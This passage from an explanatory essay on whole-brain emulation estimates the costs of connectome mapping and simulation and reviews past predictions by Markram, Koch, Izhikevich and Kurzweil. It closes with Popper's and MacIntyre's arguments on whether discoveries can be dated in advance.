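Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take:

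3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

That is a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Even at $10 an hour, the price Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, it would cost $3 trillion.

The average could be too low or too high. Proofreading just the local branches of one pyramidal neuron in the mouse's cortex, a particularly difficult type, takes about 40 hours. But 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which has only a tenth of the brain's volume. Most of these are tiny and may take much less time. Even if they took no time, the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would still need 56 billion hours at the average rate.

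### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the full cost of mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, in 2025 dollars. The totals below are their estimates per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons.

| Price per neuron | Where it comes from | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome, 1986 | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
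| $100 | Recent larval zebrafish projects | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Hoped for by 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At the worm's price per neuron, a human connectome would cost more than ten times the world's annual output. At $1 a neuron, it would cost about as much as a few very large engineering projects. In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues treat $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human connectome and $1 billion as the threshold for a mouse's. A mouse connectome would therefore come within budget at about $14 a neuron, but a human one only at about $1.

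The price fell 165-fold in roughly 40 years, halving about every five and a half years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. The $100 figure also comes from a fish larva, whose neurons are smaller and simpler than a mammal's. Proofreading alone costs about $400 for a mouse pyramidal neuron.

### How the estimate for a mouse fell from billions to $100 million

The first complete connectome of a mammal will probably be a mouse's. According to an Asimov Press essay, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated in 2023 that the images would cost $200 million to $300 million and the proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The work could take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, who coordinated the 2025 report, argues in the same essay that three advances have cut the estimate to about $100 million and five years.

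One advance is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells in water. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so they cannot separate neighbouring axons. If the tissue grows 16 times wider, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can distinguish. A team using a version of this method called LICONN traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as teams using electron microscopes. They can also label a protein that marks gap junctions, which the fly connectomes leave out.

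LICONN has so far been slow. Its team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Another instrument, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels about 56 times as fast and costs no more than $250,000, but its images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, one microscope could image a mouse brain in about seven years.

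Protein barcodes, another of Schons's three advances, help with tracing neurons. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 proteins into neurons. Each neuron produces a random subset of these proteins, which researchers reveal by staining. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. Software can match two pieces of a neuron by their barcodes, even if the tissue between them is damaged. In E11 Bio's test, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

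A mouse has about 270 neurons for every possible barcode, so the software would also need to use the location of each piece. Getting the genes into all the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injecting into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. Barcodes would be harder still to use in people, because neurons have to make the proteins while alive. Someone who wanted a barcoded connectome would have to accept a brain-wide infection with engineered viruses before death.

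The third advance is PATHFINDER, software from Google Research. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a separate model that takes in a wider area then identifies which results have a plausible shape. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. The same speedup would cut the proofreading of a human brain from 300 billion hours to about 3.6 billion, still a year's work for 1.8 million people.

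Schons's figure of $100 million for the mouse is tight but not absurd. According to Asimov Press, PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 billion cubic micrometres would take 7.4 million hours. If each hour required a person paid $10, proofreading would cost $74 million. That would leave $26 million for everything else, but Wellcome expected the images alone to cost at least $200 million. Schons's figure therefore requires barcodes to remove much of the remaining proofreading, or light microscopes to be very cheap, and probably both.

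His $100 million is only an estimate. The LICONN team worked on a 500,000th of a mouse brain, and E11 Bio on about a 50,000th. Google's developers tested PATHFINDER on images from electron microscopes, whereas the other two methods use light microscopes. A problem that appears once in a small sample, such as a distorted gel or a lost slice, could appear thousands of times in a whole brain.

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping connections across the brain. One project, led from Harvard, received $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus, about 2 percent of the brain. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected the project's funding in early 2025, although the technical work appeared to be continuing. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.7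 billion, but some of the $33 million pays for developing methods that later teams could reuse. In January 2026, Zanichelli and colleagues' summary still listed a first mouse connectome among projects that somebody might fund for $100 million or more.

### Computing power and memory

For running a model, Zanichelli and colleagues consider two levels of detail. The simpler model uses point neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and has synapses that weaken or strengthen for a short time after use. For a mouse, they estimate that each neuron needs between 0.3 million and 4 million calculations a second, and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. With 86 billion neurons, the human figures would be:

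- calculations a second: 86 billion × 0.3–4 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷
- memory: 86 billion × 15–30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. In theory, it has more than enough speed and memory to run the more detailed model.

But the per-neuron figures are too low to include updating every synapse at every step. Most programs update everything each tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses. If one update takes eight calculations, a plausible number for a simple synapse, they need:

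164 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second

This is nearly 40 times what the neurons need and more than seven times what El Capitan can do. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a human brain would need a cluster comparable to Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI. Its first 100,000 chips could in theory do 10²⁰ low-precision calculations a second.

Most of those updates are wasted, because neurons in the human cortex typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second when nothing much is happening. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. If each update takes 100 calculations and each synapse receives one spike a second, the synapses need 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 800 times fewer than before. The total falls by a smaller factor, nearly 40, because the program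 still has to update the compartments of every neuron at each time step. Keeping track of so many separate events would also reduce the saving.

Memory requirements are harder to reduce, since the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. Hardware's calculating speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips only 1.4-fold. In a brain simulation, a spike on one chip may have to reach synapses on thousands of other chips, so the processors can spend much of their time waiting for data.

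All these figures leave out neuromodulators, glial cells and long-term learning. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if an emulation has to track chemical concentrations throughout the brain, it would need 10²⁵ calculations a second, nearly a million times the figure for synapses above.

### Simulations that have already run

Several teams have run very large models on real machines.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
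|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 |
| Digital Twin Brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 2,600 |

The mouse cortex simulation is by far the smallest but has the most detailed neurons. According to SciTechDaily, the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The model includes the neurons' branches and the voltages across their membranes, and covers 86 connected regions. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as the model.

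The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a human brain, but they are point neurons with too few connections. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, while a human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, so it has at most half the real number and perhaps only a twentieth. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which is less than five bytes per synapse. It took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. At the slower speed, the five minutes that Asimov Press says the model simulated would have taken about ten hours.

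The simulation's wiring is mostly guesswork. The team divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide and used a brain scan of one team member to estimate how likely any two cubes were to be connected. At the brain's average density, each cube contains about 2 million neurons. Two cubes therefore have about 4 trillion pairs of neurons between them, but the scan provides only one probability for all of them. The program then chose the individual connections at random.

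The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-flow signal resembled a real fMRI scan, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This is a reasonable check on the activity of whole regions, but, as with the digital twins trained on brain scans, a good match does not show that the model's circuits are right.

The team that built the cerebellum model, led by Tadashi Yamazaki, gave it a more specific test by using it to reproduce a reflex that steadies the eyes when the surroundings move. One type of neuron in the model fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range measured in animals. But the cerebellum's circuit is unusually regular, and the model ran 578 times slower than real time.

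Size alone is weak evidence of how close any of these models is to a brain. The computer's workload depends on how many neurons and synapses it has to update, and hardly at all on whether the right neurons are connected. If the Fudan team had shuffled the wiring, the program would have needed about the same memory and time. A large simulation therefore shows what the computer can handle, but evidence about the brain has to come from tests such as the shuffled wiring and perturbations used on the fly model. SciTechDaily's report that the simulated mouse cortex "behaves like a real one" can be judged only by knowing which behaviour was compared, and with what. Yamazaki himself called the model "only the first step".

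### What an hour of emulation might cost

Nobody has run a human emulation, so any running cost is a calculation from assumptions. It can be estimated from memory, which an event-driven program is likely to run out of first. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would take about 16,000 to 32,000 of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the emulation would cost $32,000 to $65,000 an hour, or roughly $280 million to $570 million a year. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw 11 to 23 megawatts, while a living brain runs on 20 watts.

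This estimate assumes that the simulation keeps up with real time and that the model has no more than five compartments per neuron. It also leaves out the computer memory needed to store the long-term changes in synapses that human learning requires. The Digital Twin Brain gives reason to doubt the first assumption. At its reported speeds, simulating an hour of brain activity would take between 0.9 million and 1.7 million chip-hours, at least 28 times as many as in this estimate, although its chips were older and smaller.

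Newer chips hold more data, and renting them may become cheaper. Even so, in May 2026 the Allen Institute expected a human brain emulation to need something like an entire data centre. By comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues think a single modern chip could hold and run an emulation of a fly's brain.

### Why a living brain is harder to record than a dead one is to map

Money could solve most of these problems, but it might not be enough to record every neuron in a living human brain. Light scatters in tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the maximum depth for seeing individual cells at 1 to 1.5 millimetres, slightly deeper than Asterisk's figure. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high and 140 millimetres wide, so nearly all of it is too deep for individual cells to be seen. The neurons would also have to be genetically altered to glow when active, which doctors cannot justify doing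 throughout a healthy person's brain.

Electrodes can go deeper, but they take up space. In one study, surgeons inserted thin silicon probes called Neuropixels into the brains of eight patients during operations, for recordings of 10 to 20 minutes. Each probe picked up at most about 100 neurons at once, so recording all 86 billion neurons in a brain would require 860 million probes. The standard probe is 10 millimetres long and about 0.07 by 0.024 millimetres across, so together they would fill some 14 million cubic millimetres, about 12 times the volume of the brain. Engineers can make probes that record more neurons in less space, but the probes would have to improve enormously before a brain could survive having them everywhere.

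Brain scanners avoid surgery, but fMRI averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this trade-off between detail and coverage as fundamental, and at one point call full recordings of a human brain "permanently out of reach". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because it covers only current optical methods, electrodes and scanners. They mention "neural dust", a proposal for scattering tiny sensors through the brain, as a speculative way around the trade-off in mice. Their more cautious claim, that no foreseeable method will produce such recordings, is easier to defend.

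These restrictions don't apply to a dead brain. Researchers can cut it into slices thin enough for light or electrons to pass through, so no part is too deep to image, and stain it with chemicals that would kill a living cell. Because preserved tissue doesn't move, they can divide the slices among thousands of microscopes and spend ten years imaging them. A living brain has to be recorded all at once, while it moves with every heartbeat and breath.

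Even with a complete map of a human brain, modellers would still have to work out its function from its structure, though the map itself might help. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections in slices of living mouse cortex, then photographed the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. Surgeons sometimes remove small pieces of living human brain, which researchers can keep alive long enough to try similar measurements. They could use the results to estimate the strength of synapses across the map, but they would have no recording of the whole brain to check the estimates against.

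## How earlier predictions turned out

Several scientists have given dates for simulating a brain or explaining consciousness, and some of those dates have passed. Headlines often made the claims sound firmer than they were, so each scientist's exact words and reasons matter.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that "it is not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years". He added that if his team succeeded, they would send a hologram to TED to give a talk. Fildes's BBC News article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, reported this as a claim that a detailed, working artificial brain could be built within a decade. Markram said that his team could do it in that time, but he did not predict that they would.

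His main evidence was the Blue Brain Project, which he had launched in 2005 with IBM and EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It began by simulating a column of rat cortex, using model neurons far more detailed than point neurons. By 2013, according to National Geographic, the model had 100 columns of about 10,000 neurons each. That total of about a million neurons was just over 0.001 percent of the number in a human brain.

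Markram admitted that he had only "a tiny, tiny fraction" of the data he needed. He planned to list the active genes in each type of neuron, then deduce from that list how the cells behave electrically and how their branches grow. His ten-year forecast therefore depended on more measurements, faster computers, and a method of deduction that nobody had shown to work for a whole brain.

The year after the speech, John Horgan pointed out in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that Blue Brain's model had no senses or movements, and that its activity resembled sleep or an epileptic seizure. When Dharmendra Modha of IBM, a rival of Markram's, announced in 2009 that his team had simulated a cat's brain, Markram accused him of "mass deception" because the simulated neurons were so simple.

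Markram later played down what his simulation would do. In 2013 he complained that people thought he wanted to build a "magical model that will eventually speak", and accepted some of the blame, saying that a TED lecture has to be very general. But he had said similar things outside TED. In Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, a film-maker who followed him for ten years recalls Markram saying in their first interview that a full simulation "would have a consciousness" and "would speak languages".

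### The protest of 2014

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of its two largest research grants. Markram said the project could simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade, moving his date from 2019 to 2023. Erin McKiernan, who builds models of single neurons and liked his approach, told National Geographic that she did not expect this to happen in ten years.

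The project was supposed to receive €1 billion. The Commission would pay roughly half, and researchers across Europe would have to raise the rest, largely from national funding bodies.

On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission a letter of protest, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The first signatories of the letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), included Peter Dayan, who had helped to link dopamine with reward learning, and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October. They argued that the project's approach was too narrow and might well fail. The project's leaders had just cut a branch of neuroscience and 18 laboratories. The signatories also criticised how the project was run. If a review could not fix this, they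 wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers. They pledged not to apply for partner projects if the Commission did not adopt their recommendations, a boycott that would have threatened the half of the budget that partners were meant to raise.

The project's members replied that the letter had saddened them and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns. By September more than 750 people had signed.

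Frégnac and Laurent (2014) argued in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that a large simulation makes little sense without data to constrain it and a precise hypothesis to test. Neuroscientists had no detailed connectome to guide the simulation and no common format for their data, and the Human Brain Project had not said which biological hypotheses it would test. Its supporters pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project, which went on to succeed. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project, unlike the Human Brain Project, had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems.

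Many of the critics had a stake, because they feared that the project would take money from other research. But Frégnac and Laurent had joined it at first, although they disagreed with "certain promises used to sell it". In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from Nature, the Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have won its grant without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". When a date helps a project win a billion euros, it is a poor guide to what the scientists involved expect.

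The Commission's independent reviewers told the project to define its goals more clearly and bring back the branch it had cut. In February 2015 its board voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee that included Markram. The project then concentrated on databases and tools that other researchers could use for their own simulations. A press article excerpted in downes.ca's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* describes this change as a rebranding. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, replied that its founders had proposed such tools from the beginning.

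### What the two projects delivered

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, and had involved around 500 scientists. They produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, six of them previously unknown, and a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also began a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

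These were respectable results for a research programme. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the Commission's ten-year assessment as strongly positive. EBRAINS runs the project's tools and so has an interest in the verdict, but the assessors were independent. However, the project failed to combine its results. Frégnac, who had stayed a member, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said that even near the end the robotics researchers had "zero link" to the clinical ones.

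Blue Brain continued separately, mostly with Swiss public money, until the end of 2024. One of its last large models covered 4.2 million neurons in the sensory cortex of a young rat, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Nobody had traced the wiring of that piece of cortex, so the researchers placed realistic neuron shapes in a digital atlas and inferred synapses mainly from where the branches came close together. This reproduced the known connections of one kind of inhibitory neuron, but they had to add rules for others. After almost 20 years, the method of deduction in Markram's plan worked only partly, in a small region of a rat's brain.

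Markram blames the Human Brain Project's troubles on neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision". He could fairly add that he lost control of the project after less than two years, and that it received much less than the promised €1 billion, so nobody ever carried out his plan in full. But he kept control of Blue Brain, which followed his approach for far longer and never came close to simulating a human brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked the film-maker how, if the simulated activity had looked different, anybody would know whether it was right or wrong. More money would have bought faster computers and more recordings, but it would not have answered that question.

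### A bet about consciousness

In Bremen in June 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years.

Koch had reasons for his confidence. He had worked for years with Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and thought that consciousness might be explained in a similar way. They already had a candidate explanation, groups of neurons firing in step about 40 times a second. Crick was even more optimistic than Koch. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), he predicted in 1996 that researchers would find the neural correlates of consciousness by the end of the century, about four years away. He made the prediction when Nikos Logothetis described a way to study consciousness by showing each eye a different picture.

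Accounts differ on the terms of Chalmers and Koch's bet about consciousness. In Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, Horgan writes that researchers had to find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness. The Debrief's *25-Year Academic Wager Settled as the Mystery of Consciousness Remains Elusive* quotes New Scientist's version, a "specific signature" of consciousness. According to a Nature report quoted in Leiter Reports' *Chalmers/Koch bet regarding consciousness* (2023), researchers had to discover the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness. A mechanism is much harder to find than a pattern, because a pattern might accompany every conscious experience without explaining any of them.

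Koch and Chalmers had no neutral judge, so they settled the bet themselves in New York on 23 June 2023, the evening the Cogitate consortium presented its first results. "It's clear that things are not clear," Chalmers said. Koch agreed and fetched the wine. He then made the same bet for another 25 years, to 2048, when he will be 91 and Chalmers 82.

Koch lost the bet even on the easiest version of its terms, and the field was not obviously closer to an answer. In 1998 he favoured one explanation, the 40-hertz theory. By 2023 many competing theories had replaced it, and speakers at the conference worried about how many there were. Still, Chalmers had the easier side, since "not within 25 years" is a fairly safe bet for most hard problems. The new bet needs better terms to settle anything. The two men could name the experiment that would count and appoint someone else to judge it.

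### Computers the size of a brain

Eugene Izhikevich made a more modest prediction. In 2005 he simulated one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses. The simulation took 50 days on 27 processors. TCU 360, a student news site, later reported him as saying that he and his colleagues might be able to run a model of that size in real time by 2016, using just under a million processors.

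His figures are consistent. Fifty days is 4.32 million seconds, so running the model in real time would have taken 27 × 4.32 million, or about 117 million, of his 2005 processors. Doing it with a million would require each processor to be about 117 times faster. Over 11 years, that means doubling in speed every 19 months, roughly the pace people then expected. On these assumptions, 2016 was also the earliest that anyone with a million processors could reach real time.

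| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 2005 | 100 billion | 4.3 million |
| IBM's SyNAPSE | 2012 | 530 billion | 1,500 |
| K computer, general network | 2013 | 1.73 billion | 2,400 |
| Digital Twin Brain, Fudan | 2024 | 86 billion | 65–119 |

The SyNAPSE figures come from Popular Science (2013) and the K computer figures from Medical Xpress (2013). The comparison is rough because the models differ in detail. The prediction of 2016 was correct as an earliest date but too optimistic as a hope. Eight years later, even the Fudan team's simplified network was at least 65 times too slow.

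Izhikevich was right about the number of processors but wrong about their speed. Sequoia, the machine IBM used, already had more than 1.5 million processor cores in 2012. But even if the SyNAPSE simulation's running time had fallen in proportion to the number of neurons, a version with 86 billion neurons would still have run about 240 times slower than real time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many more predictions, with similar results. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a $4,000 computer to reach it by 2019. The supercomputer Sequoia reached it in 2012, at least in theoretical peak speed, about two years later than he predicted. His second prediction was much less accurate, since even $4,000 spent entirely on graphics cards in 2019 would have bought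 less than 1 percent of that speed at standard precision.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain that Kurzweil treats biological evolution, technology and computing as parts of one accelerating trend. Extending that trend is a reasonable way to predict the speed of supercomputers, which engineers had been improving steadily for decades, but it is a much weaker reason to expect software that works like a brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and expected scientists to build them largely by scanning the brain and working out what its regions do. He also predicted that tiny robots would scan the brain from inside its blood vessels by the late 2020s, a deadline that has not yet passed.

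By the mid-2020s, software could hold a conversation and write programs, but its developers had trained it on text instead of working out how the brain does these things. Kurzweil was therefore partly right about what computers would be able to do, but he was wrong about the method. Izhikevich was more accurate about the method when he told National Geographic in 2013 that other technologies would match the brain's abilities before a simulation did, and that the problem would then no longer be interesting. The first half of his prediction has come true, at least for conversation and programming.

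### Predictions that were too cautious

Some predictions have failed because progress was faster than expected. In 1979 Crick advised neuroscientists not to ask for the impossible, such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. In 2025 MICrONS, a group of American laboratories, published a wiring map of about a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons. The group had not recorded every neuron, and people had proofread only a small share of the wiring, so Crick's example is not yet fully achieved, though it no longer seems impossible.

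Crick therefore underestimated what microscopes and computers would do over 46 years and overestimated what a clever experiment would reveal about consciousness in four years.

IBM's cat simulation also came sooner than many researchers expected. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, it surprised them because Modha had skipped the mouse, the obvious next animal. Three years later his group ran a network with about six times as many neurons as a human brain. Markram was right that these networks were not brains, but the cautious predictions about computing were wrong. The estimated price of a mouse connectome has also fallen, from billions of dollars to about $100 million, though nobody has yet made one for that price.

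### Ninety-five predictions about AI

A handful of famous cases could mislead, but nobody has compiled a good larger collection of predictions about brain simulation. The nearest substitute is the set of predictions about human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied in 2012. Researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

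The predicted years varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between forecasters were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, a range that included 21 of 62 predictions classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of 33 others (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that forecasters prefer a date close enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. They also tested the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found it inaccurate, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

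The comparison between experts and others was mistaken. Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the spreadsheet had no column for whether somebody was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Several people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation. In the table below, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can handle any kind of mental task.

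| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The differences between groups are large, but some of the groups are very small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with only 65 predictions left after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This gap doesn't show which group knows more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

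The preference for dates about 20 years away remained after the correction, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a forecaster can keep giving such dates without trying to protect her reputation. If she always thinks that AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it has not arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about 50 percent. Her median is therefore 23 years away whenever anybody asks, though she may be wrong about the 3 percent.

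The collection also leaves out most of what experts thought. People who expect something dramatic soon are more likely to write books about it, and publishers are more likely to want those books. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that such effects make public predictions of human-level AI less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. In 1973 Donald Michie published a survey that asked computer scientists when they expected computers to reach adult human intelligence. Their most common answer, which few people now remember, was "More than 50 years", according to MIRI, the research institute that commissioned the collection. That now looks like a good answer.

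### Which kinds of prediction to trust

Predictions about hardware were the most accurate. Kurzweil's prediction of the fastest supercomputers' speed was off by two years, and Izhikevich correctly predicted that somebody would build a machine with a million processors. Observers could also measure the errors, such as a computer being 65 times too slow, and see the gap shrinking. Both men did worse at predicting how fast each processor would be or what that speed would cost.

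There is less evidence about how well unit costs have been predicted than people often suppose. The price of mapping a neuron has fallen a lot, but this counts as a successful prediction only if somebody predicted it. The examples here show only that Crick was too pessimistic about mapping, and that a recent estimate for the mouse may have been too high.

Predictions that depended on understanding the brain did badly. Crick, Koch and Markram all gave dates that passed without the result, and nobody can say how far off they were because nobody knows what remains to be discovered. Markram's case also shows that a project can produce many useful parts and still fail to combine them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which needs only time and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind but much worse at predicting insight.

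This pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small and selective to prove it. Crick and Koch were collaborators, so their errors are hardly independent, and Markram's two deadlines belong to one plan. People also remember spectacular failures better than dull successes, and a different selection could include plenty of bad predictions about computer hardware. The record is a good reason to distrust a confident early date for any project that still needs a theory of the brain. But it gives little reason to conclude that such a project will take a century, since the scientists who said "impossible" about a cubic millimetre of brain were wrong too.

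## Whether a discovery can be dated in advance

Crick, Koch and Markram may simply have guessed badly, but some philosophers think that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in principle. If these philosophers are right, nobody can reliably predict the date of a simulated human brain while the simulation depends on future discoveries.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history and to predict its next stages. His argument, as quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, has five steps:

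1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can be a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore theories that set out to make such predictions have a misconceived aim.

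The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defends it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper found this reasoning convincing but accepted that it was not a strict proof. He also claimed to have a proof, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

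Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and by then he has invented the wheel himself, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. Syscoi's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021) describes a 1972 lecture in which he argued that nobody can predict social events the way people can predict physical ones.

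### What the argument rules out

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, calls Popper's argument a trick of definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but don't know now. By that definition nobody has future knowledge now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know. That is true of such questions, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any.

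This is logically correct but doesn't help forecasters much. The writer agrees that science has produced an enormous amount that nobody anticipated and will probably continue to. Popper's conclusion about science could therefore be true even if he failed to prove it.

A more useful reply, which the same article mentions but doesn't pursue, is that people can foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. MacIntyre's forecaster could likewise have said, "Within ten years someone will find a way for two men to move a stone that now takes ten," which describes what the wheel does without inventing it.

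Someone forecasting brain emulation can likewise specify how to recognise the missing discovery without knowing what it is. For example, she can predict that researchers will find a rule for predicting a neuron's responses from its synapses and receptors as accurately as a repeat recording of the same neuron would. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments rule out predicting the content of the rule, but not predicting that somebody will find it by 2050.

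MacIntyre's point applies more strongly to predictions about consciousness. Koch and Chalmers bet on a discovery, but accounts still differ on whether the bet was about a pattern or a mechanism. If explaining consciousness requires a concept that nobody has yet, people can't say in advance even what the explanation must do, so any predicted date would be for something unspecified.

Popper's proof about predictors doesn't rule out forecasting the date of a discovery, but a related result in logic limits how this can be done. In any consistent system of mathematics that covers basic arithmetic, no computer program can use the length of a provable statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A mathematician searching for a proof therefore has no general way to know how long the search could take. Because the result only excludes a method that works for every problem,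 people can still give odds on a particular one, just as an insurer can give odds that a house will burn down without knowing which night or why.

An insurer, though, has records of thousands of similar houses. The arguments from logic don't rule out forecasting a discovery, but they provide no evidence for a forecast, so a forecaster has to find that evidence elsewhere.

### Discovery steps and scaling steps

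The evidence available for forecasting a date depends on whether the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call grind or insight. An emulation needs both grind, to apply known methods on a larger scale, and insight, to find ideas that nobody has yet.

| What a human emulation needs | Kind of step | What a date could be based on |
|---|---|---|
| Images of a whole brain | Scaling | Speed and price of microscopes |
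| Traced neurons | Mostly scaling | Hours of proofreading per neuron |
| A large enough computer | Scaling | Price of computing and memory |
| A list of the details that matter | Discovery | Tests on small animals, not yet done |
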